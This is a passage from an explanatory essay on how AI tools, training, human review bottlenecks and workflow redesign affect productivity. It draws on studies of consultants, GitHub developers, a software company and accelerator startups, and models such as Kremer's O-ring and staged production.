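ChatGPT brought consultants much closer to the specialists. Those comfortable with coding scored within 5 points of the specialists on the coding and statistics tasks. *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, an earlier version of the study and the source of most of these figures, states that the least experienced coders gained most on those two tasks. But the consultants comfortable with coding gained slightly more than average on coding and considerably more on prediction. The trial therefore does not show that AI replaces a background in coding or that it consistently makes one more valuable.

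Afterwards, all the consultants answered technical questions without ChatGPT. Wiles and colleagues found no evidence that those who had used it did better. The paper's earlier version made the stronger claim that people retain little or no knowledge once they lose the tool. The newer wording is safer because the comparison group had also spent up to three hours on data science, with help from websites, so equal scores could mean that both groups learned something. Three hours is also a short time to learn data science.

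Consultants who had used ChatGPT also became worse at predicting which problems it could solve, and were overconfident compared with the other group. So a lesson in prompting and several hours of practice improved their work but harmed part of the judgement they would need to decide when to rely on AI.

Other studies suggest that people can learn from AI under some conditions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at chats during technical failures, when support agents had to work without the AI assistant's suggestions. During these failures, agents who had used the assistant for only a month were not much faster than before they had it. After three months they were clearly faster, which suggests they had learned from the suggestions. The improvement appeared among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who had often ignored them. Failures were rare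 and may have coincided with unusual chats, so these estimates are rough.

Cruces and colleagues also gave their participants an exercise without AI, in which the gap between education groups remained. Heavy AI users did well on the original task regardless of how much time and effort they put in, but they did substantially better on the exercise without AI only if they had also worked hard on the original task. Participants chose how hard to work, so the harder workers may have been more able to begin with. But the pattern fits the Texas experiment, in which students used ChatGPT to learn, and learned more than the others. The BCG consultants, by contrast, were trying to finish a task before time ran out.

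### What this means for training as an investment

The BCG trial suggests that a firm can obtain a new capability from AI without its staff acquiring the knowledge behind it. The firm then loses that capability when the licence ends or the tool fails. A firm that plans to keep the tool may not care whether a consultant can write code without it, but the missing knowledge becomes a problem when someone has to check the AI's work or when a task is beyond what the AI can do.

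AI can also raise or lower the value of ordinary training. Suppose a €3,000 course in data analysis raises the value of an analyst's work by €5,000 a year without AI, and so pays for itself in about seven months. If AI does most of what the course teaches, the course may add only €1,000 a year for an analyst who has AI, and take three years to pay off. If the course teaches analysts to catch errors that AI often makes, it might add €8,000 a year and pay off in under five months. A firm that uses AI therefore needs to measure the course's value among analysts who have AI, because results from before it adopted AI could overstate or understate that value.

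Training in how to use AI has a different risk. It is useless to the firm without the tool, and the firm may have to repeat it when the tool changes. Lessons in phrasing questions for a chatbot may be of limited use to an analyst who now has an agent write whole reports. Lessons in checking figures against their sources should stay useful for longer, because analysts need to check figures whichever model wrote the report.

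### Few trials separate training from access

Few trials assign AI training separately from access to AI, and good evidence on what people produce is rarer still. European firms that spend more on training see larger gains from AI, but they chose their own training budgets. The earlier BCG experiment assigned a prompting guide at random, with mixed results. The table shows which cells each study covers when the human change is training or guidance in using AI. "Neither" means no AI and no such training or guidance.

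| Study | Training or guidance | Neither | AI alone | Training alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Three-hour session | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Ni and colleagues | None | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Otis and colleagues | None | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Cruces and colleagues | None | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Anand and Idan | Roadmap of topics | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
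| Wiles and colleagues | Short ChatGPT lesson | Yes, with a lesson on web resources | No | No | Yes |

The support agents received their AI assistant only after a three-hour online training session with its developer, so the 15% gain is the combined effect of the AI and the training. The BCG consultants' gains in data science also combine the two effects. At Alibaba, by contrast, the two groups of agents differed only in whether they saw the AI's suggestions, and weaker agents still improved. This counts against the strong complementarity claim, at least if the required complement is training in how to use AI.

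*Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of training at the clothing retailer Gap. All 388 participants could use Copilot, an assistant made by Microsoft, where the researchers work. One group learned about Copilot's features and basic prompting. The other learned to treat it as a "thought partner", giving it background information and improving its answers through conversation. Each participant then wrote a response to concerns about AI at the company. The "thought partner" training was associated with better documents, but only among the best ones.

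This evidence is too weak to guide the choice of a training course. The first group took part in the morning and the second in the afternoon, so the time of day could explain the difference. The second group had also just done a task in pairs under a strict procedure, and technical problems had kept many of them from meeting their partners. The comparison of individual documents covers only 210 people, and losses were uneven between the groups. A language model graded the documents, and its scores were sensitive to their length. Even without these problems, the experiment could not show what training adds to AI alone, because both groups received some training.

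Two newer trials compare training with access alone, but neither has posted results. *Moving Laggards* (Alfaro and colleagues, 2026) is a registered trial of about 10,000 employees at a large European bank who already have AI tools. It randomly assigns them to short training sessions, emails encouraging them to use AI, both or neither. This tests every combination of training and emails, but not of training and AI access, because everyone has access. Three of the investigators work for OpenAI, and the main outcome is the number of messages employees send to OpenAI's tools. A rise in messages wouldn't show that employees had produced more.

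Roldan Mones (2026), in *A Randomized Evaluation of the Impact of GenAI Training*, plans a test closer to what firms need to know. It involves more than 700 client managers at about 300 BBVA bank branches in Spain and Mexico. All have AI, and managers at a random half of the branches also receive about three hours of training in using it for their daily work. The outcomes include sales, customer satisfaction and the scores that determine bonuses. The trial is due to end in June 2027.

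The BBVA trial covers only two of the four cells, AI alone and AI with training, but these may be enough to estimate the interaction. As with the BCG prompting guide, the training should do little for people without AI, so the difference between the two groups is roughly the interaction. That assumption would fail if the session also taught managers to prepare better for client meetings, since that would help them without AI.

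The trial may be too small to show whether the training is worth its cost. The three-hour session takes less than 0.2% of a working year, so leaving aside the trainers' fees, it is worthwhile if it makes a manager 0.2% more productive for a year. Roldan Mones calculates that the trial can reliably detect effects of about 0.23 standard deviations or more, though taking managers' past results into account should improve this. If the standard deviation of managers' results is 20% of the average, 0.23 standard deviations is a gain of 4.6%. The trial would therefore probably not detect a 2% gain in productivity, even though that would make up for the time spent in training about ten times over.

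## Human bottlenecks in the workflow

A well-trained analyst who writes twice as many reports with AI adds little to the firm's output if the partner who must check them has no time. Economists first studied such weak links in terms of quality rather than speed. In *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, Kremer (1993) studied products that require many tasks, where a mistake in any one can ruin the result. The name refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because its O-rings malfunctioned at a low temperature.

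In Kremer's model, a worker's skill, q, is the average share of the product's full value that remains after the worker's task. Multiplying these shares gives the average share that remains in the finished product. Suppose a client report is worth €10,000 if perfect and goes through five tasks, each with a q of 0.9. Its average value is €10,000 × 0.9⁵, or €5,905. Kremer assumes that quantity can't make up for quality, so two mediocre copywriters can't replace a good one.

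If AI raises q to 0.99 in four of the tasks but the partner's final check stays at 0.9, the report is worth €8,645. Even perfect AI in those tasks couldn't raise its value above €9,000. AI also makes improving the partner's check more valuable. Raising the check's q to 0.99 would have added €590 before the firm had AI and now adds €865. The economist David Autor, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), drew the same conclusion about automation in general, that making some steps more reliable, cheaper or faster raises the value of the steps people still do.

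Kremer also considered products made in stages, where workers can discard a defective item before anyone does more work on it. Late mistakes waste the most work because they ruin what every earlier stage produced, so firms put their most skilled workers at the end. The partner who signs off client reports is an example. If AI speeds up the early stages, the extra work therefore tends to pile up in front of the people who are hardest for the firm to hire more of.

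### A model of work in stages

The O-ring model explains why a weak step lowers value, but not how much of a gain in speed gets past a slow one. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, built a model for that purpose and applied it to software. They divide software production into six stages: lines of code, files, commits (sets of related changes that a developer saves together), pull requests, projects, and releases (packaged versions for users). Output at the first stage is simply the effort that goes into writing code, including any help from AI. At each later stage s, output is

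yₛ = [α·yₛ₋₁^ρ + (1 − α)·eₛ^ρ]^(1/ρ)

- yₛ is the output of stage s, and yₛ₋₁ is the output of the stage before it, or upstream output.
- eₛ is the effective input at stage s, meaning human effort plus whatever AI contributes at that stage.
- α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on upstream output.
- σ is the elasticity of substitution between upstream output and effective input. Below 1, plenty of code can't make up for a shortage of reviewers.
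- ρ = (σ − 1)/σ expresses σ as an exponent. It is negative when σ is below 1.

AI can raise eₛ in two ways. It can augment people, so that h hours of effort count as B × h hours, with B above 1. Or it can produce an amount a of output that a person must review. The usable amount is the smaller of a and φ × h, where φ is the number of units a person can review per hour. If a reviewer can check five drafts an hour and has four hours, AI drafts beyond the twentieth add nothing. Full automation is the extreme case in which φ is so large that review takes no time.

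Now suppose AI multiplies upstream output by A, while effective input at the next stage stays the same. Output at that stage is multiplied by

[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ)

Here θ is upstream output's share of the square bracket in the production formula before the change, or α·yₛ₋₁^ρ divided by the whole bracket. A 1% rise in upstream output raises the stage's output by about θ%. The formula follows because the change multiplies that share by A^ρ and leaves the remaining share, 1 − θ, unchanged.

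For illustration, let θ be 0.5 and A be 2.8, which is a 180% increase. If σ is 0.25, ρ is −3 and A^ρ is about 0.046. The bracket comes to 0.523, and raising it to the power −1/3 gives 1.24. A 180% gain upstream has become a 24% gain one stage later. Better AI would hardly help, because as A grows without limit, A^ρ shrinks to zero and the formula approaches a ceiling of

(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1))

which is 1.26 in this case. The ceiling exists only when σ is below 1. When σ equals 1, the formula becomes A^θ, and the gain is 1.67 times with no upper limit.

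| Elasticity σ (θ = 0.5) | Upstream output × 2.8 | Upstream output × 10 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.24 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 1.47 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.67 | 3.16 | None |
| 2 | 1.79 | 4.33 | None |

When σ is 0.5, the ceiling is 1/(1 − θ), a formula the economist Charles Jones derived for the automation of part of an economy. An earlier paper, *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars*, used the idea that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link to help explain why some countries are so much richer than others.

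An elasticity (σ) below 1 is a stricter condition than complementarity in production. Suppose a stage produces 100 units, with θ at 0.5. If σ is 0.25, doubling either upstream output or human effort raises production to 121, and doubling both raises it to 200, an interaction of about 58. If σ is 2, doubling either one raises production to 146, and doubling both still raises it to 200, an interaction of about 9. Both interactions are positive, so the inputs pass the four-cell test in both cases. But doubling human effort increases the percentage gain from doubling upstream output only if σ is below 1. That gain rises from 21% to 65% with σ at 0.25, and falls from 46% to 37% with σ at 2.

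### Why a tool nearer the final stage can matter more

When work passes through several stages, the same formula applies at each one. With θ at 0.5 and σ at 0.25, a tool that multiplies output by 2.8 at one stage multiplies it by 1.24 at the next and by 1.10 at the one after that. A much weaker tool can raise final output more if it is used later. One that raised middle-stage output by 30% would raise final output by 11%.

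At the consulting firm, a tool that helps the partner check reports a little faster could therefore be worth more than one that drafts them almost instantly. So a tool's effect on drafting speed is a poor guide to its value, even when comparing two tools.

AI coding tools have moved towards the later stages. Autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, helps only with writing lines. Demirer and colleagues distinguish two kinds of agent. Sync agents work while the developer watches, producing code and files, and can also help prepare commits and pull requests. Async agents work on a task autonomously and return a finished pull request. In their account, neither kind contributes directly at the project or release stage.

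### What more than 100,000 developers produced

Demirer and colleagues tested the model with data on over 100,000 developers who use GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They combined public records of the developers' output with usage data from Microsoft, which owns GitHub. Their matched event study, a form of difference-in-differences, paired each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one who didn't.

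The non-adopters' figures come from exactly one year earlier, because a comparison within the same year could understate or overstate the gains. Many developers who appeared not to use AI in 2025 may have been using it privately, and the rest may have been unusually inactive. Both members of each pair had to be active on the matching date, because people tend to try new tools when they are already busy. The table shows the gains 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, once the initial experimenting had passed.

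| Output | Autocomplete | Supervised (sync) agents | Autonomous (async) agents | Sum of the three, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,630% |
| Files | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 150% |
| Projects | 14% | 26% | 14% | 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | No estimate | 30% |

Gains shrink towards the final stages for every type of tool, though not at every step. For example, autonomous agents increased the number of pull requests by more than the number of commits, which makes sense because they create pull requests themselves.

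The best-known figures from the study, gains of 180% in commits, 50% in projects and 30% in releases, are the sums in the last column. They don't describe any actual group of developers, because the autocomplete estimates come from people who subscribed in 2022 and the others from people who adopted agents in 2025. The sums also exaggerate the drop from commits to releases, because the commits figure includes autonomous agents and the releases figure doesn't. Without those agents, the gain in commits is about 145%, still almost five times the gain in releases.

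All these figures are averages of individual percentage changes, and such an average can be far larger than the change in total output. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their combined output rises by only 11%. In the study, the least active quarter of developers had the largest percentage gains. Supervised agents raised commits by 217% among these developers and by 62% among the most active quarter. A software company whose professional developers are already busy should therefore expect gains closer to 62%.

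### How much rests on the elasticity of 0.25

To estimate how easily upstream output can replace human effort, Demirer and colleagues used only the results for autocomplete, because it acts at a single stage. They started from its 228% gain in lines of code and assumed that θ and σ were the same at every stage. The values that best matched the gains at the five later stages were a θ of about 0.75 and a σ of about 0.25. With these values, the formula gives gains of 54%, 30%, 19%, 13% and 9% from files to releases. The observed gains were 51%, 36%, 11%, 14% and 10%.

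Taken literally, this result means that further improvements in writing code would, by themselves, barely increase releases. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by just over 9%, hardly more than the formula gives for autocomplete. A tool that increased the number of projects by 20% would raise releases by 13%.

But the low elasticity depends heavily on the first step, where a 228% gain in lines becomes a 51% gain in files. Lines of code are the least reliable of the six measures, since a tool can encourage longer code that does nothing more. If the calculation starts from files instead, an elasticity of 1 (with θ at 0.65) fits the four later gains as well as 0.25 does. With an elasticity of 1 there is no ceiling, so the ceiling is not well supported, although the shrinking of the gains is. Demirer and colleagues answer that autocomplete is less prone to wordiness than agents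 are, because the developer accepts or rejects each suggestion. They also describe the exercise as suggestive rather than as a measurement of how software production works.

If supervised agents affected only lines of code, the same values of θ and σ would give gains of about 58% in files and 32% in commits, but the actual gains were 187% and 109%. Demirer and colleagues conclude that agents also help directly at the later stages, which fits what these tools do. But the gains would also exceed the predictions if the stages were less restrictive than the autocomplete results suggest, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

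Developers chose whether and when to adopt each tool, so some of the gain may reflect a busy period or a new ambition rather than AI. As a check, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits. Adopting Docker, a tool for packaging software, was followed by a lasting rise of 23%, some of which may be a real benefit of Docker. Even if all of it were bias, most of the 109% gain in commits from supervised agents would remain. The gain in releases is only 20%, so a much smaller bias could explain it, although Demirer and colleagues report that the two products' effects were much smaller than AI's at every stage. The releases result is also fragile because, of the three products with separate estimates for supervised use, only Claude Code shows a clear rise in releases (29%). The estimates for GitHub's agent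 and OpenAI's Codex are close to zero.

The release and commit figures also cover different groups of developers. A percentage change can't be calculated from zero, so the release figures exclude anyone who published no release in the weeks before adoption, leaving 3,522 of the 14,026 autocomplete users. If people who publish regularly are also more active, they would have smaller gains at every stage, and part of the apparent drop would come from comparing different people. But the pattern holds among developers at different levels of activity, so this difference is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

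Releases are a crude measure of value, because a developer might use AI to put three times as many improvements into each release without publishing more often. The number of projects is also a crude measure, because a project is not a stage that code passes through. Someone who used AI to improve one project thoroughly would record many more commits but no more projects, without having met any bottleneck. The study also covers only public code, so it leaves out most of the software that companies write for themselves or their clients.

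The study observes developers with and without AI under their existing review arrangements. It has no group whose human capacity at the later stages grew for reasons unrelated to AI, so it does not cover all the cells of the four-cell test. The complementarity between AI and human effort is therefore an inference from how gains shrink, given the form of the model. A direct test would randomly assign both AI and extra reviewing time.

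### More apps but no more use

Even if AI helps developers finish more software, people might not want it, so Demirer and colleagues counted new products in four online marketplaces. Apple's App Store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for Google's Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026. On Google Play, the number of new apps a month fell over a long period to about 42,000 in early 2025, then recovered to about 60,000. Additions to SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, did not accelerate.

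Total use of new products did not rise with their number. Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new products received in their first three months. These totals were roughly the same in 2025 as in 2024 on the App Store and Google Play, and they fell on Chrome, continuing an earlier decline. A growing share of new products had almost no users. The share of new App Store apps with fewer than 10 ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%, and the share of new Chrome extensions with fewer than 10 downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

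A human bottleneck could produce this result. If AI makes it easy to write and publish an app but not to test it, polish it and work out what users want, the stores will fill with apps that few people use. Weak demand could also produce it, because people have limited time for apps and find most of them through search rankings and recommendations. A store with twice as many equally good apps may therefore get no more use in total. Demirer and colleagues can't tell these explanations apart. The difference matters to firms because more testing and better review would help only if the cause is a human bottleneck.

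Their conclusion that the new apps don't even give users a better choice seems too strong. They argue that if the apps suited some people better, more of them would reach a modest audience, but the share that does has fallen. The number of apps reaching that audience can still rise if there are enough new apps. For example, if the number of new apps on the App Store each month doubled from 50,000 to 100,000 while the share with at least 10 ratings fell from 21% to 14%, the number with at least 10 ratings would rise from 10,500 to 14,000. Some users may be better off even though total use is flat. It may also be too early to tell, since the data end in early 2026, about a year after agents came into wide use.

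### A company that ordered twice the output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* examines the stage where work piles up at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year. Output was measured by merged pull requests per engineer, which are code changes accepted into the company's codebase. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. The company had many new projects and didn't limit spending on AI tools, so its results are probably better than most firms could expect.

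The company reached its target after ten months. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the target. Working more days accounted for at most a fifth of the increase in pull requests.

It is uncertain how much of the doubling was due to AI. The researchers' preferred difference-in-differences estimate is that AI raised a developer's output to about 1.5 times its earlier level by April 2026. Starting to use AI added only about 12%, and most of the gain is associated with accumulated use. But productive developers may simply use AI more, and a stricter comparison puts the average gain at about 14%. The rest of the doubling came in early 2026 to all developers at once. Better models and automated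 review may have caused it, but so may something unrelated to AI.

Newer projects showed a gain of 44%, but those begun before 2022 showed a gain of only 12%, which could have been due to chance. This fits a trial by the research organisation METR in which AI slowed experienced developers working on mature code.

Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level because there were more developers and each produced more. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review. The company coped mainly by having software review the code.

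| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| With an automated review | 19% | 84% |

Combining these shares with the growth in volume shows how little careful human review could expand. The number of pull requests with a human comment rose to about 1.7 times its earlier level, not much more than the number of reviewers did. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. Pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

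Careful review therefore behaved like a bottleneck, but it didn't limit the company's output, because the company stopped requiring it for much of the code. The staged model allows for this, since automated review adds to the effective input at the review stage. A bottleneck can depend partly on policy. If the consulting firm no longer required a partner to read every report, its limit would become the number of reports it could safely send out unread.

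Whether the software company's decision was good depends on how many errors got through and how much harm they did. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but they would not reflect faults that customers discover months later, or code that becomes hard to change because nobody understands it. The study also has no data on sales or customers' use of the new features, so it measures the gain in merged code but not any gain in the company's earnings.

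Among pull requests that people reviewed, those written by AI took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to approval or rejection than the same author's other pull requests that month, after adjusting for size. They needed no more rounds of revision, so the delay doesn't seem to come from fixing bad code. The company decided which pull requests to label as AI-written, and those labelled may have been harder to assess in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

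Everyone got automated review at about the same time as the new target, whether or not they used AI to write code. The study therefore can't show how much AI would have raised output under the old review process, or what automated review would have achieved without AI-written code. Its evidence on complementarity is mostly descriptive, but it shows where there were too few people to handle a large increase in AI-assisted work.

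### When people move their effort to the remaining tasks

The formula for how gains pass from stage to stage holds human effort at the later stages constant. But an analyst who saves ten hours of drafting by using AI could spend those hours checking. In the earlier illustration, where a 180% gain upstream became a 24% gain one stage later, 20% more human effort at the later stage would raise that gain to 47%. The ceiling would also rise by 20%, from 1.26 to 1.51 times the original output.

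Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, build their model around this shift of effort. Product quality again equals the qualities of the individual tasks multiplied together, and a worker divides a fixed amount of time among those tasks. When a machine takes over a task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better, which Gans and Goldfarb call the focus mechanism.

Suppose an analyst spends 30 hours on a report, 10 on each of three tasks, and reaches a quality of 0.8 on each. If the report's quality is the product of the three, it is 0.512. AI then takes over one task, and the analyst spends 15 hours on each of the other two, which raises their quality to 0.9. If the AI is as good as the analyst was, the report's quality rises to 0.648. If the AI's quality is only 0.7, the report's quality still rises, to 0.567. An AI that is worse than a person at a task can therefore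 improve the finished product, as long as the person uses the saved time to improve the other tasks.

Automating one task also changes what the firm would gain from automating another. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that firms may therefore need to adopt several tools together, even if AI improves gradually, and that evaluating tools one task at a time can mislead. They also find that workers' income can rise under partial automation, because the tasks left to people become more valuable. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a lawyer who no longer has to review routine documents and can put more care into strategy. Gans adds that the effect on wages becomes harder to predict once a firm could credibly automate the whole job.

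*Automation Enables Specialization* reports a field experiment with supermarket cashiers that supports the focus mechanism. Cashiers normally scan purchases and collect payment, and those who scanned faster took longer over payment. The researchers rotated them between ordinary counters and counters where they only scanned, and cashiers put more effort into scanning at the scan-only counters. Customers may have behaved differently at the two kinds of counter. Scanning also requires much less judgement than reviewing a report, so the experiment supports the general idea more than its application to knowledge work.

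The focus mechanism also depends on what the firm does with the saved time. The analyst's firm could spend the 10 hours on other reports instead. With an AI that reaches 0.7 and no extra time for the other two tasks, each report's quality would fall to 0.448, but the firm could produce 50% more reports. That pays only if clients buy enough of them at the lower quality. The software company's developers seem to have made a similar choice, using AI to submit many more pull requests while the typical reviewer commented on no more of them than before. This may be because the company's target counted merged pull requests, not reviews.

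## Redesigning work around AI

Redesigning work around AI means changing which tasks people do, in what order, or who does them. The software company that doubled its output did this when it stopped requiring a person to review every code change. Redesign differs from buying a tool or training people to use it. If the consulting firm only gives its analysts an AI tool, they still draft each report and the partner still checks it at the end. If the firm also teaches them to spot the tool's typical errors, they do the same work in the same order with more skill. The firm redesigns the work if AI drafts straight from the client's accounts, an analyst looks only at figures that don't match, and the partner settles the main conclusion with the client before anyone writes the report.

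Many organisations have adopted AI tools without redesigning work around them. Wharton describes studios where staff copied material into a chat window and pasted the answer back into their work. Individuals learned what AI could do, but the organisation didn't change how it worked. Studios that then tried to automate whole workflows found that these depended on unwritten rules that only their staff knew, and some employees were reluctant to help write them down.

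### Why the order of the steps matters

Part of the gain from redesign comes from fewer handovers between people and AI. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps. A person can do each step by hand or with AI's help, or AI can do it alone. In this model, a chain is a run of neighbouring steps that AI does alone.

Suppose a client report takes six steps of two hours each. AI can do three of them almost instantly, but an analyst needs an hour to check the work each time it comes back. If the AI's steps alternate with the analyst's, the analyst makes three checks and the report takes 9 hours instead of 12. If the firm can group the AI's steps together, one check is enough and the report takes 7 hours. AI alone therefore saves 3 hours, reordering alone saves nothing, and the two together save 5. The extra 2 hours come from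 combining AI with the new order, using the same tool and the same analyst.

Giving AI a step that it does badly can save time overall. Suppose a task has three steps in a fixed order, and AI is good at the first and third. If an analyst does the middle step by hand, it takes two hours, and checking AI's work on the other steps takes two more. If AI does all three steps, the analyst needs only a single one-hour check but spends 2.5 hours repairing the middle step, which is longer than doing it by hand. The total falls from 4 hours to 3.5. A manager who compared people and AI one step at a time would miss this saving.

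Errors also build up over long chains of AI steps. If AI gets each step right 95% of the time, and errors in different steps are unrelated, it gets three consecutive steps right only 86% of the time. With only one check left, the analyst has more errors to catch and may find it harder to tell where they began.

### The mapping problem

A firm must also work out which steps to hand to AI and how to rearrange the rest. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) calls this the mapping problem, which means discovering where and how AI creates value in a firm's production process. It is hard because AI has many possible uses and the best ones differ from firm to firm. People tend to start with the task in front of them, such as drafting an email, and may never ask whether the firm still needs the steps around it.

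The three researchers tested whether examples from other firms would help. They studied 515 startups in an online accelerator that the business school INSEAD ran in autumn 2025 to train and advise young firms. The median team had four people. Buteau reports in *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work* that every startup received about $25,000 in credits and tools from companies such as OpenAI and Google Cloud. All could also attend three hours of technical training a week, on topics such as building agents.

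The researchers randomly divided the startups into a treated group of 255 and a control group of 260. The two groups attended different one-hour workshops each week. The control group studied general entrepreneurship, such as how to define an ideal customer and test an idea. The treated group studied firms that had reorganised their work around AI, using diagrams of the workflow before and after the change.

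*Redesigning Workflows for AI*, by Nielsen, describes four of these cases. FazeShift, which collects payments that customers owe, replaced an eight-step process in which clerks carried data between spreadsheets, accounting software and bank websites. AI now moves the data, and people handle only the exceptions. At Gamma, which makes presentation software, one product manager could release features that used to need a whole team, but someone now had to test whether the AI's versions were better. The founder of Ryz Labs had several AI coding tools build the same product in different ways and tested the best version with users. Ranger sold software testing as a manual service, learned which steps were routine and automated them. It also put off raising outside money.

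| Outcome | Treated startups compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| AI use cases | 8.8 against 6.1 (44% more) |
| Tasks completed | 12% more |
| Chance of gaining paying customers | 18% higher (11 percentage points) |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as much |
| Outside capital sought | 39.5% less (about $220,000) |
| Demand for labour | No change |

The treated startups found most of their extra uses for AI in product development and strategy, while both groups used AI about equally for writing and research. The additional tasks were internal, such as building products and financial models. Treated firms did not meet more customers or investors, so the workshops seem to have helped them make things faster without increasing their sales effort.

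The rise in use cases is strong evidence that the workshops changed what founders did with AI, though founders reported the uses themselves. In *The Mapping Problem*, a blog post written with AI's help, thinkingaides notes that two people independently checked whether each reported use was valid and new. But according to the trial's registration, Kim, Kim and Koning's *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (2025), the workshops explicitly encouraged founders to apply AI across the firm. Founders who heard that message every week may have been readier to list small uses. thinkingaides also points out that the study counted tasks without measuring their quality. This matters for uses such as having an agent write plans for clinical trials, where a mistake may not be noticed within ten weeks.

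The fall in demand for capital was in how much founders said they wanted to raise, not in what they raised or spent. AI may have reduced the money they needed, but they had also learned from Ranger's example to sell first and look for investors later. A founder could follow that advice and ask for less money without becoming more productive.

### Why the revenue figure needs care

Revenue among young firms is very uneven, so a few successes can dominate an average. Suppose the treated and control groups each have 250 startups, of which 225 earn $1,000 and 25 earn $10,000, for a total of $475,000 per group. If one treated startup earned an extra $427,500 and nothing else changed, the treated group's revenue would be 1.9 times the control group's, even though the other 249 treated startups had gained nothing.

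The result doesn't depend on a single firm. Kim and colleagues compared the two groups at several points in the distribution of revenue and found the largest gains at the 90th percentile and above. About 25 startups in each group lie above the 90th percentile, so one lucky firm can't move it much. Still, 25 startups are a small basis for a claim about the value of redesign, and the typical startup may have gained little. thinkingaides mentions a chart in which 46.6% of treated startups and 48.1% of the others had revenue. The chart probably describes the end of the programme, because only about a third had revenue at the start. If so, the median startup in both groups earned nothing, and the treated group's lower share would be hard to reconcile with the finding that treated firms were more likely to gain paying customers.

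Another reason for caution is that the registration lists revenue among several secondary outcomes, and a study with many outcomes has more chances to find a large difference by luck. The primary outcomes were the number of AI uses, an index of progress (whether a startup had a product, customers, revenue and investment) and survival six months after the programme, which could not yet be measured when the paper appeared in March 2026. The paper's analysis also omits 70 of the 585 startups enrolled according to the registration. The two groups analysed are almost equal in size, which is reassuring, but the firms missing from one group may have differed from those missing from the other.

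The results don't support Buteau's conclusion that the workshops multiplied the success of the most promising ventures. A startup in the top tenth at the end was not necessarily ahead at the beginning, and according to Nielsen the gains were not strongly concentrated among startups that began ahead. The workshops may have helped firms whose success was hard to predict, which would be less useful to an investor trying to pick winners in advance.

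### What the startups reveal about complementarity

Every startup in the experiment had AI, so the study measures the benefit of knowing how to reorganise for a firm that already has AI. As in the BBVA training trial, this benefit equals the interaction between AI and that knowledge only if the workshops would have no effect on a firm without AI.

That is plausible for FazeShift's automated payments but not for all the cases. Ranger sold a service by hand before building a product, which a founder without AI could also do. If such advice accounts for part of the treated group's success, the interaction is smaller than the measured gain. The control group's workshops also offered useful business advice, so the experiment compares two kinds of advice for firms with AI.

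The researchers also only offered workshops on redesign and left founders to decide whether to act on them. The 90% gain in earnings over equally equipped peers is therefore an average over everyone offered the workshops, including founders who changed nothing. In his opening summary, Nielsen attributes it only to startups that redesigned whole workflows around AI. The gain for those startups could be larger, but comparing them directly with the rest would not reveal it, because founders who act on advice are probably unusual.

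The abstract also concludes that AI itself improves firm performance. Since access to AI didn't vary, this conclusion relies on using the workshops as an instrumental variable for the number of AI uses. Buteau reports the resulting estimate as a 26% rise in revenue for each additional use. Compounded over the 2.7 extra uses, that multiplies revenue by about 1.9, so the estimate is roughly the workshops' effect on revenue expressed per use. It is too high if the workshops also taught founders better business strategy or helped them improve uses of AI they already had.

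*Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's article about the study, describes the mapping problem as the ultimate obstacle, rather than the cost of AI or a lack of skills. The experiment can't rank these obstacles because it gave both groups money and technical training, which removed two of them in advance. A startup without an engineer or credits might have learned about FazeShift's workflow and been unable to copy it.

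It is also unclear whether a large company would gain as much. Nordqvist (2026), in *Startups given examples of AI workflows found more uses for the technology*, notes that the paper is preliminary and that the programme selected its firms for high growth. Four founders can change how they work within a week, but an established firm has to change the jobs of people who weren't at the workshop, which takes money and time.

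New firms can avoid that problem by organising around AI from the start. *AI-Native Firms*, a study of American startups, finds that those built around AI are 25% smaller than others of the same industry and age but have comparable valuations. Entry-level workers' and managers' shares of staff are each roughly 15% lower. These findings are correlational, and investors' enthusiasm for AI may explain some of the firms' higher value per employee.

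### One person or two at Procter & Gamble

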